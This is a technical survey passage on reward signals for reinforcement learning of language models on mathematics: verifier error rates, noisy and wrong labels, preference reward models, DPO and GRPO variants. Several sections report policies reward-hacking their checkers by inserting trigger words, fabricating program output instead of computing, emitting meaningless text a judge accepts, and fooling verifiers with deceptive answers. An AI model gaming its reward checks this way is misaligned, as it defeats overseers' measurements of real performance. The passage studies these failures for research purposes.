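The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so a paper that names Math-Verify but not the setting omits an important detail. But at least half of the test pairs for each checker involved whitespace or punctuation variations that a policy may seldom write. The percentages apply to Xin's mix of rewrites and aren't error rates on a policy's own answers.

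Xin also looked for false positives by changing answers by one. The SymPy checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every changed answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. AIME answers are too small for this to matter.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled 8,000 model responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label them. Its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. When three rule-based checkers accepted an answer from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, was only 86% on average and as low as 78% on the hardest set. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. The same checker may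 therefore make more errors as the policy improves.

Some published error figures are shares of the rejected responses, while the FNR is a share of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% turned out to be correct. If a policy solves 80% of its problems and the checker has an FNR of 14%, about 36% of the rejected responses are correct.

Language models used as verifiers more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones, but AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model cited by Gupta and Joshi, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its J of 0.59 is close to that of the language model in Cai and colleagues' test, which mostly erred by accepting wrong answers.

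### Random flips

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and deliberately swapped the rewards for right and wrong answers on randomly chosen questions. With rewards swapped on 40% of the questions, J averages 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were swapped. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

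The starting score of 5% makes this result look more impressive than it is. Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for the same base model, so much of the rise probably came from learning to answer in the expected format. Relative to 64.6%, clean rewards added about 11 points and flipped rewards about 7, so the flips removed roughly a third of the gain. Tolerance for flipped rewards also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although J was still 0.4.

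Lower noise does less harm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, and two runs with 10% flips achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from exact rewards. The paper goes too far when it attributes this to GRPO being immune to such noise, on the grounds that standardising cancels any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards. Flips shift and rescale the average reward, but individual rewards stay scattered, which is why the standard deviation in the earlier example didn't shrink along with the signal.

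In theory, a positive J affects only how fast the policy learns, a result that *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives for an idealised version of GRPO without regularisation. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters still lost accuracy on GSM8K to false positives and false negatives, even with many more rollouts per problem.

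A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the reward signal shrinks while the penalty stays the same. In Mroueh's recurrence, random errors replace the 1 in the exponent with J, and the standard deviation becomes that of the noisy rewards. In the earlier example, the policy settled at about 45% under perfect rewards, but with the language model's error rates from MATH-500 it would settle at about 23%, however long training lasted. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) trained with a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered those models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, and that restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

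It isn't clear whether false positives or false negatives do more harm at the same J. On programming tasks with J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied both rates on programming tasks and found that neither type of error was generally preferable.

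### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Even a perfect checker can give wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Earlier researchers had built such a dataset and found that training on it did little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels, mostly because these were correct, which left 12,769 problems.

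They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for three passes, using 16 rollouts per problem. With every label wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean labels, 10.0 points lower on the AIME and 8.5 points lower on the AMC. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, worked at least as well as training on all-wrong labels. The average drop in accuracy across benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

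The policy earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from the clean ones. It already tended to give these wrong answers, so its rollouts often matched the labels, and training made the mistakes more frequent. For k above 1, pass@k fell up to 6.1 points below the base model's. Using random whole numbers as labels left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model.

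*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a wrong label can produce a reward only if some rollout gives that answer. If none does, every rollout gets 0 and the problem contributes nothing to training. A wrong label is therefore more harmful if it matches a mistake the model often makes than if the model would never give that answer.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

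The policy can also learn to cause checker errors, because training reinforces whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of three to six decimal numbers, whose true answers they could always compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps of 64 problems, with four rollouts per problem, and built a different error into the checker in each run. The table gives pass@1 on 500 new problems.

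| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
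| Accepts any response with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that moderate random errors mainly delay learning. The delay was long for OLMo. When the check rejected half of the right answers, the model was 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

The systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker tolerated approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so rewards were identical within most groups and learning stalled. The polite opening word had a similar effect. Once the policy always used it, right and wrong answers earned the same reward, although the word itself did not harm the arithmetic.

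The programming word made the policy collapse because the policy learned to write a short program and make up its output instead of doing the sum. Egashira and colleagues measure this kind of effect by the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. If it is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good solutions, and accuracy usually levels off below the clean result. If it is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training rewards bad solutions and accuracy collapses. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage usually disappears before it does harm.

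False negatives did much less harm. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100% at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic almost as usual. OLMo evaded the language detector by adding repetitive text.

These triggers were artificial, but policies also find weaknesses in real verifiers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o fell. The policy had learned to produce meaningless text that the verifier accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that in a run with another judge, 94% of the responses turned into the same empty phrase.

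A weak verifier doesn't always lead to this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks, and the share of false positives didn't grow. The faulty programs passed by accident, and the models didn't learn a general way to produce more of them.

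### Why the results are compatible

J is an average over the responses that the policy writes, and training changes those responses. Random errors occur at the same rates whatever the policy writes, so J stays fixed and, if it is positive, training keeps favoring correct answers. If the policy can trigger false positives, the FPR climbs towards 100% and J falls towards zero, even if it started near 1. J rises during training if the policy can avoid false negatives, which is why Qwen recovered from a checker that at first rejected nearly everything.

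When a problem has a wrong label, training rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the errors don't partly cancel as random flips within a problem would. The correctly labelled problems still train the model toward right answers, so the harm grows with the share of wrong labels.

The disagreement about noise is also smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with the reward reversed on 40% of questions, and called the model robust. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% wrong labels, and called noisy data destructive. These losses are similar, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and algorithms.

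### Remedies

Most remedies either make the answer check more accurate or correct the update for the check's known error rates. The gains below were measured on different models and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Gain in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV | 2.6 to 2.8 points | Steps take 6% longer |
| Hybrid verifier | 2.3 points | Training takes 25.7% longer |
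| xVerify instead of Math-Verify | 0.8 points | A language model must judge the answers |
| Forward correction, real verifiers | 1.2 to 2.8 points | Needs an estimate of the FNR |
| Noise-corrected GRPO, reward models | Up to 6.7 points | Needs a small labelled calibration set |

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Huang and colleagues use a similar hybrid, which runs Math-Verify first and gives the answers it rejects to an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems and compared the best checkpoint of each run. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with Math-Verify alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The gap didn't close with further training, but there was only one run per verifier, so training noise could account for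 some of it.

A second verifier that checks only rejected answers can reduce false negatives, but it can't remove false positives and may well add some. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported, so it is unclear how reliable it would remain in a longer run.

The gradient corrections follow from the formula for J. If both error rates are known, the training program can replace each reward r with

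$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

whose average equals the true reward. With the language model's rates on MATH-500, an accepted answer gets +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. But the smaller J is, the more the correction amplifies the noise. With 40% flips, the two values are +3 and −2.

GRPO's standardisation would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after that step, as do El Mansouri and colleagues. Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate. Sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small verifier during training can provide an estimate of this rate. In tests with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, this method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The gains with real verifiers were much smaller.

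El Mansouri and colleagues estimate one pair of error rates for the whole dataset and assume that J is positive. Neither correction identifies which verdicts are wrong, so a correct average may help little when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for a dataset with 50% wrong labels, and it still didn't help. Four other variants of GRPO, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did no better.

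Repairing the data was the remedy that worked for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 tasks that required writing a database query. Training on the corrected set instead of the original improved accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points for five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Those tasks aren't mathematics, but the errors were real mistakes by human annotators.

Errors that the policy can trigger need a different approach. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

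### Offline accuracy as a predictor

Researchers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses, which helps to rule out bad ones. In the VerifyBench experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, 81% accuracy means J = 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed the policy's learning, so these judges' errors were probably systematic.

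Among better verifiers, higher accuracy does not reliably make a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifier, which raised its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that Math-Verify had rejected. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored only 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original, because it learned to produce outputs that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher.

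In a controlled experiment, Egashira and colleagues modified a checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. The modified checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any fixed set of responses, but training with it led to lower accuracy, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Testing verifiers with deliberately deceptive answers exposes weaknesses that average accuracy misses. Huang and colleagues tried 13 types of deceptive answer on 471 problems. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often easy to fool, and in the worst case one type of answer succeeded 77.9% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives a verdict directly, accepted about 1% or less of the answers of the types they highlight. When they trained a policy with xVerify, the reward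 stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score until the end of training. But the original DeepSeek verifier also failed many of these tests and still worked well in training, perhaps because Qwen2.5-7B never produced answers that exploited its weaknesses, as a stronger policy might have.

The most direct check is to compare the verifier with a more reliable one during training. Huang and colleagues did this at every checkpoint, using GPT-4o to score responses to 1,000 training problems. The two verifiers' scores diverged at about the step where the hacking began.

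## Reward models trained on pairwise preferences

A preference reward model can score a solution without an answer key. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better, and use its scores as the reward. The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use mainly for open-ended conversation, where no rule can decide whether a response is right. In mathematics, the model can score a proof, an explanation or an unfinished attempt. But it learns to predict which response would be marked as better, and that isn't always the correct one.

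### The Bradley–Terry model

Most preference reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the standard derivation. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and it beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives

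$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88% of the time.

To get a model that produces such scores, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, the language model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the added layer computes the score at the token that ends the response. Training then minimises a loss for each pair, where c is the chosen response and r the rejected one:

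$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the gradient is about seven times as large. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* that this leaves an unknown offset for each prompt, because adding the same number to every score for that prompt does not change the loss. A wrong solution to one problem may score 3 while a correct solution to another scores −1, so no fixed score separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

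### Where the pairs come from

People can choose the better response in each pair, as annotators did for HelpSteer3-Preference. A language model can do this at much lower cost. Fan and colleagues estimate that judging one pair with GPT-4o would cost between 0.1 and 0.4 cents. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models that several research groups have used to train policies, uses 26 million pairs curated through a combination of human and AI labelling.

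Neither kind of judge necessarily checks the mathematics, so a judge may prefer a clear but wrong solution to a terse correct one. If the problems have answer keys, developers can instead pair a right solution with a wrong one to the same problem and mark the right one as better. A reward model trained on these pairs learns something closer to correctness, and it can then score solutions to problems without answer keys.

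Fan and colleagues made preference pairs without labels. They cut mathematical web text into openings of 512 tokens and continuations of 1,024 tokens. For each opening, the true continuation was the chosen response, and the other continuations in the batch were rejected responses. A batch of 32 passages yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. Training on 11 million tokens raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B by up to 16.1 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response.

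The gain was only 4.6 points when Fan and colleagues cut the text at sentence boundaries. They think that cutting anywhere kept more passages from the same document together in a batch, which made the mismatched continuations harder to reject. But the model still learns which continuation belongs to which passage. A fluent solution with an arithmetic error also fits its problem, so these pairs give only indirect information about correctness.

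### Judges that compare two solutions

A standard reward model scores one solution at a time. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a judge that takes a problem and two solutions together, writes out its reasoning, and labels each solution right or wrong instead of scoring it. To pick the best of many solutions, they run a knockout tournament between solutions with different final answers. If only one solution in a pair is labelled right, it advances. If both are, one is chosen at random, and if neither is, both are eliminated.

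For the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each of about 426,000 problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged solutions in 343,000 tournaments, which produced 2.2 million comparisons. Liu, Yao and colleagues used answer keys to select the 1.3 million comparisons in which Gemini labelled both solutions correctly. A format check reduced these to 432,000 judgments, on which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge solutions without an answer key.

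On MATH-500, a single solution from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 42.0% of the time. With 64 solutions to choose from, the methods chose the right answer at these rates:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PairJudge RM with a tournament | 65.6% |
| Most common answer | 58.8% |
| EurusRM-7B, the best preference model that scores single solutions | 53.4% |
| A model that reads pairs but gives scores without written reasoning | 49.0% |

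The last row shows that reading two solutions together isn't enough to explain the gain. The written reasoning and the training data probably matter more. Simply counting the policy's own answers also worked better than any of the scoring models, which is a bad sign for using preference scores as rewards.

Liu, Yao and colleagues used their judge only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. In GRPO, comparing every pair in a group of eight solutions would take 28 judgments, each with its own written reasoning. A group of 64 would take 2,016 judgments, while a scoring model would need only 64 short passes.

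Generative reward models write a critique of a response before scoring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a switch from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which did not give good results with this method, to a model already trained in reasoning. Developers can train such a judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 when it agrees with the annotators and 0 otherwise. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) argues against treating preference labels as verifiable rewards in this way, because preferences are probabilistic and a right-or-wrong reward discards the Bradley–Terry model's estimate of how likely each choice was.

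### DPO, which needs no reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy itself on the pairs. No reward model scores anything, and in its basic form the policy writes no new rollouts during training. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

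Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a new score, β times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began.

Small changes to the probabilities of many tokens are enough to fit a pair. Suppose both solutions have 500 tokens and β is 0.1. If training makes each token of the right solution 1% more probable, the whole solution becomes about 145 times as probable. If it also makes each token of the wrong solution 1% less probable, the two scores differ by 1.0, which gives a 73% preference for the right solution.

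The loss depends only on the difference, so it can also fall while the right solution becomes less probable, as long as the wrong one loses probability faster. A fixed set of pairs also becomes less relevant as the policy changes and starts to make different mistakes. Iterative versions of DPO address this by building new pairs from solutions that the current policy generates.

The Tülu 3 project used DPO as a stage before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the later stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, so DPO had left room for improvement. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. The DPO pairs covered many kinds of task, so these figures are weak evidence of how DPO performs when trained only on right and wrong solutions.

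### Preference scores inside GRPO

Every rollout in a GRPO group answers the same problem, so subtracting the group's average score removes the unknown offset in the preference scores. PPO has no group average, so its value model has to learn the offset for each problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble because it can turn a negligible difference in scores into a strong signal. Suppose four solutions are all correct and the reward model scores them 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00. The average is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Yet by the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.02 means that the first solution would beat the third only 50.5% of the time.

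With exact match, this group would leave the policy unchanged. With the preference score, the update depends on whatever distinguishes the four solutions, which among correct solutions may be length, layout or a confident tone. If one style scores 0.01 higher in group after group, the policy will learn it. StructReward's cut-off of 0.0001 on the standard deviation wouldn't exclude this group. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be only ±0.01, and this group would affect the update much less than one with widely spread scores.

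The same property gives a signal when every rollout is wrong. If the scores are −1.0, −1.4, −1.5 and −2.1, the advantages are +1.27, +0.25, 0 and −1.52, whereas exact match would give four zeros. This signal helps the policy learn from a problem it can't yet solve if the best-scoring solution got furthest before its mistake, but it only teaches the policy to present wrong solutions better if that solution was merely the most polished.

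In a group with both right and wrong solutions, differences in style compete with correctness. A simple model shows by how much. Let right solutions score Δ higher than wrong ones on average, and let scores within each kind follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the policy solves the problem with probability p and the group is large, the average gap between right and wrong advantages is

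$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 + s^2}}$$

With exact match, s is zero and the gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares the two for reward models of different quality.

| How often a right solution outscores a wrong one | Share of the exact-match gap, p = 10% | Share of the exact-match gap, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 29% | 45% |
| 92% | 51% | 71% |
| 98% | 67% | 83% |

Even a reward model that ranks 92% of such pairs correctly loses about half the signal on a hard problem. Random errors in an answer check cause a similar loss. But the remaining differences in the reward model's scores often aren't random, because they come from features of the text that the policy can learn to produce.

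### Using only the ranking

A reward model trained on comparisons has learned which response is better more reliably than by how much. For this reason Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, discard the sizes of the scores. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, ranks the G responses in a group from 1 (best) to G (worst) and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

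This limits the influence of extreme scores. If four solutions score 10, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.73, −0.55, −0.58 and −0.60, so it discourages the last three almost equally. GOPO gives them +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. The solution with the suspicious score of 10 still gets the largest advantage, but the other three now get clearly different ones.

GOPO doesn't solve the problem of near-ties. It spreads the four correct solutions scored between 1.99 and 2.01 across the full range from +2 to −2. Since each solution gets its own rank, even the two with identical scores of 2.00 receive +0.67 and −0.67. A GOPO trainer could average tied ranks, but two solutions whose scores differ by 0.001 would still get different ranks.

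Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following. In the summarisation and chat runs, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. With GPT-5 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy beat the GRPO policy from the same training step in 52% to 61% of summarisation comparisons and 46% to 59% of chat comparisons. Some of the extra speed may come from larger updates. In groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the GOPO policies also moved away from the starting model faster.

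None of those tasks was mathematics. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against learned scores for solution steps and got an average of 37.1% on seven benchmarks with GOPO and 36.4% with GRPO. They trained once with each method, so the 0.7-point difference is too small to favour either.

### Llama policies trained on preference scores

Fan and colleagues tested whether their web-trained reward model could improve a policy. They trained two Llama models with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems, using eight rollouts per problem and five passes through the data. The rewards came from the web-trained model, two Skywork models, or a control. The control had the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct base as the web-trained model, but its scoring layer had random weights and it received no reward training.

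| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |
| Web-trained, 7B | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Untrained control, 7B | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |

The policies are Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the best test accuracy a run reached during the five passes, which overstates how well all the rewards perform, especially those with unstable results.

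With the control, the smaller policy gained 13.1 points on MATH, or 86% of the 15.2 points it gained with the web-trained reward. Much of the jump from 26.8% may have come from a change in format or length, since the policy had only 512 tokens for each response. The trained model beat the control in every test, and Fan and colleagues conclude from this that the learned signal drives the improvements. But the margins were 2.1 points on MATH for the smaller policy and about one point or less in the other three tests, which is too small to support such a strong conclusion.

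The gains on the larger policy are much smaller, and the Skywork models did better on MATH there. The web-trained model scores 57.0% on RewardBench 2 and the smaller Skywork model 74.7%, but the policies trained with them were never more than 2.8 points apart. As with answer checkers, a large difference in offline accuracy led to a much smaller one in the trained policies. Fan and colleagues did not train with exact-match rewards, so we can't tell from their results whether a preference score is better or worse than an answer key.

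### Direct comparisons with exact match

Experiments that change only the reward are rare. In the clearest one, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on 5,000 MATH problems with PPO, rewarding one run by exact match and the other by scores from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Both runs used the same settings and the same problems in the same order, for 60 iterations of 1,024 rollouts.

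| Policy and reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 71.6% | 38.7% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Exact match | 79.8% | 41.3% | 47.8% | 14.3% |
| Preference score | 78.8% | 38.8% | 47.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 68.4% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 8.5% |
| Exact match | 82.4% | 46.5% | 49.6% | 13.5% |
| Preference score | 79.8% | 43.6% | 51.8% | 14.9% |

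Averaged over these four benchmarks, the gain from the preference score was 82% of the gain from exact match for the smaller policy and 95% for the larger one. Exact match did better on OlympiadBench for both policies, by 2.5 and 2.9 points. On AIME, each reward did better for one of the two policies, so the results don't show that a preference score helps more on hard problems. On MATH-500, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the one-point difference between the smaller policies is not meaningful.

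Training the 4-billion-parameter policy took 3.0 hours with the preference reward and 2.6 hours with exact match, so preference scoring added about 15% to the training time. Exact match needed 5,000 answers, while the Skywork model had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. Those pairs may have included mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions, in which case answer keys contributed indirectly to the preference score.

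Yin and colleagues also ran the preference model on 5,000 chat prompts instead of the mathematics problems. The smaller policy still reached 79.2% on MATH-500. They found that wrong reasoning fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%, so the gain wasn't just better formatting. But if rewards for good conversation improve mathematics about as much as rewards for right answers, this test probably measures an ability the base model already had, which many kinds of training can bring out. It may therefore understate how much the choice of reward matters in a longer run.

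Tülu 3 tested whether to add a preference score to a verifiable reward. All runs trained on GSM8K with PPO and gave 10 points for a correct answer. Some also added the score of a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences labelled by AI. Both versions were run with six KL penalties. The verifiable reward alone gave better GSM8K accuracy, and the combined reward gave noisier results, particularly on the average of all the paper's benchmarks.

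*Tulu 3* therefore advises against adding the reward model's score. The result applies to one general-purpose reward model and one easy benchmark, and a model trained on pairs of mathematical solutions might do better. However, GSM8K accuracy was highest when the researchers used the same reward model as the starting point for PPO's value model, where it helped to predict rewards without changing them.

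*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) compares three kinds of reward: scores from ordinary preference models, rule-based answer checks, and judgments from a language model that reasons about several solutions before comparing them. The language-model judge produced the best policies on mathematics and physics problems, including those with answers that are easy to check. However, the three rewards didn't use equal compute, because the researchers first trained the judge with verifiable rewards and it had to write out its reasoning during policy training.

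### Over-optimisation of a learned score

A preference score is only an estimate of quality. Early in training, score and quality usually rise together. Later, the policy gains more and more of its reward from the reward model's mistakes, so the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how it grows with optimisation strength, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

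If 1% of a policy's rollouts are wrong but contain a phrase that the reward model scores far above everything else, a group of eight contains exactly one such rollout about 7% of the time. In those groups, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage close to +2.65, the same as the only correct solution in a group would get under exact match. GOPO limits the advantage to +2 but still reinforces the phrase.

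The problem can appear when a reward model only selects among solutions, before it is used for training. Fan and colleagues had their reward models choose among up to 32 solutions per GSM8K problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As the number of solutions grew, the choices of one model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss improved at first, then got worse, and finally fell below random selection. More solutions gave it more chances to find a bad one that it overrated.

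Fan and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a penalty on the squared scores, which keeps them close to zero. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions before levelling off. The penalty prevents the reward model from giving extreme scores based on noisy comparisons, but it adds no information about which solutions are right.

The same pattern can appear in training even when exact match is part of the reward. When Pronesti and colleagues added exact-match rewards to learned step scores and trained for three times the usual period, the average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while accuracy on MATH fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Responses also became 2.4 times as long.

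Yin and colleagues saw no such decline, even without a KL penalty. But each of their runs had only 61,440 rollouts, just over 1% of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which is too few to test DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking in large-scale training.

A KL penalty slows over-optimisation but also holds back useful changes. If some problems have answer keys, a trainer can regularly measure accuracy on them and stop training when accuracy starts to fall. The trainer can also keep training the judge on the policy's current outputs. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a judge trained on the policy's own outputs worked better than both a judge trained on other outputs and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was prompted but given no extra training.

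Exact match has a related weakness. In the Tülu 3 experiments, policies that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all benchmarks, even with a purely verifiable reward. The GSM8K reward still measured GSM8K answers accurately, but it didn't measure the other abilities that the policy was losing.

### Problems without an answer key

The case for preference models is strongest where exact match can't be used. Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof or an explanation and have no short answer to compare. When Liu, Yao and colleagues prepared problems for their judge, they removed proofs, multiple-choice questions, and badly formatted or unanswered items, which left only half of the original 859,000 problems.

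Yin and colleagues' preference run produced most of the exact-match gain without using the answers to the 5,000 MATH problems. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same reward model could train a policy to write proofs. MATH problems are common in training data, and a model with 8 billion parameters can probably recognise many correct solutions to them. It is much less likely to detect a subtle gap in an unfamiliar proof.

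A preference score can also reward qualities that an answer key does not measure. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the smaller policy won 29.9% of comparisons after training on mathematics problems with an exact-match reward, and 34.3% after training on the same problems with a preference score. It won 61.2% after training on chat prompts with the preference score.

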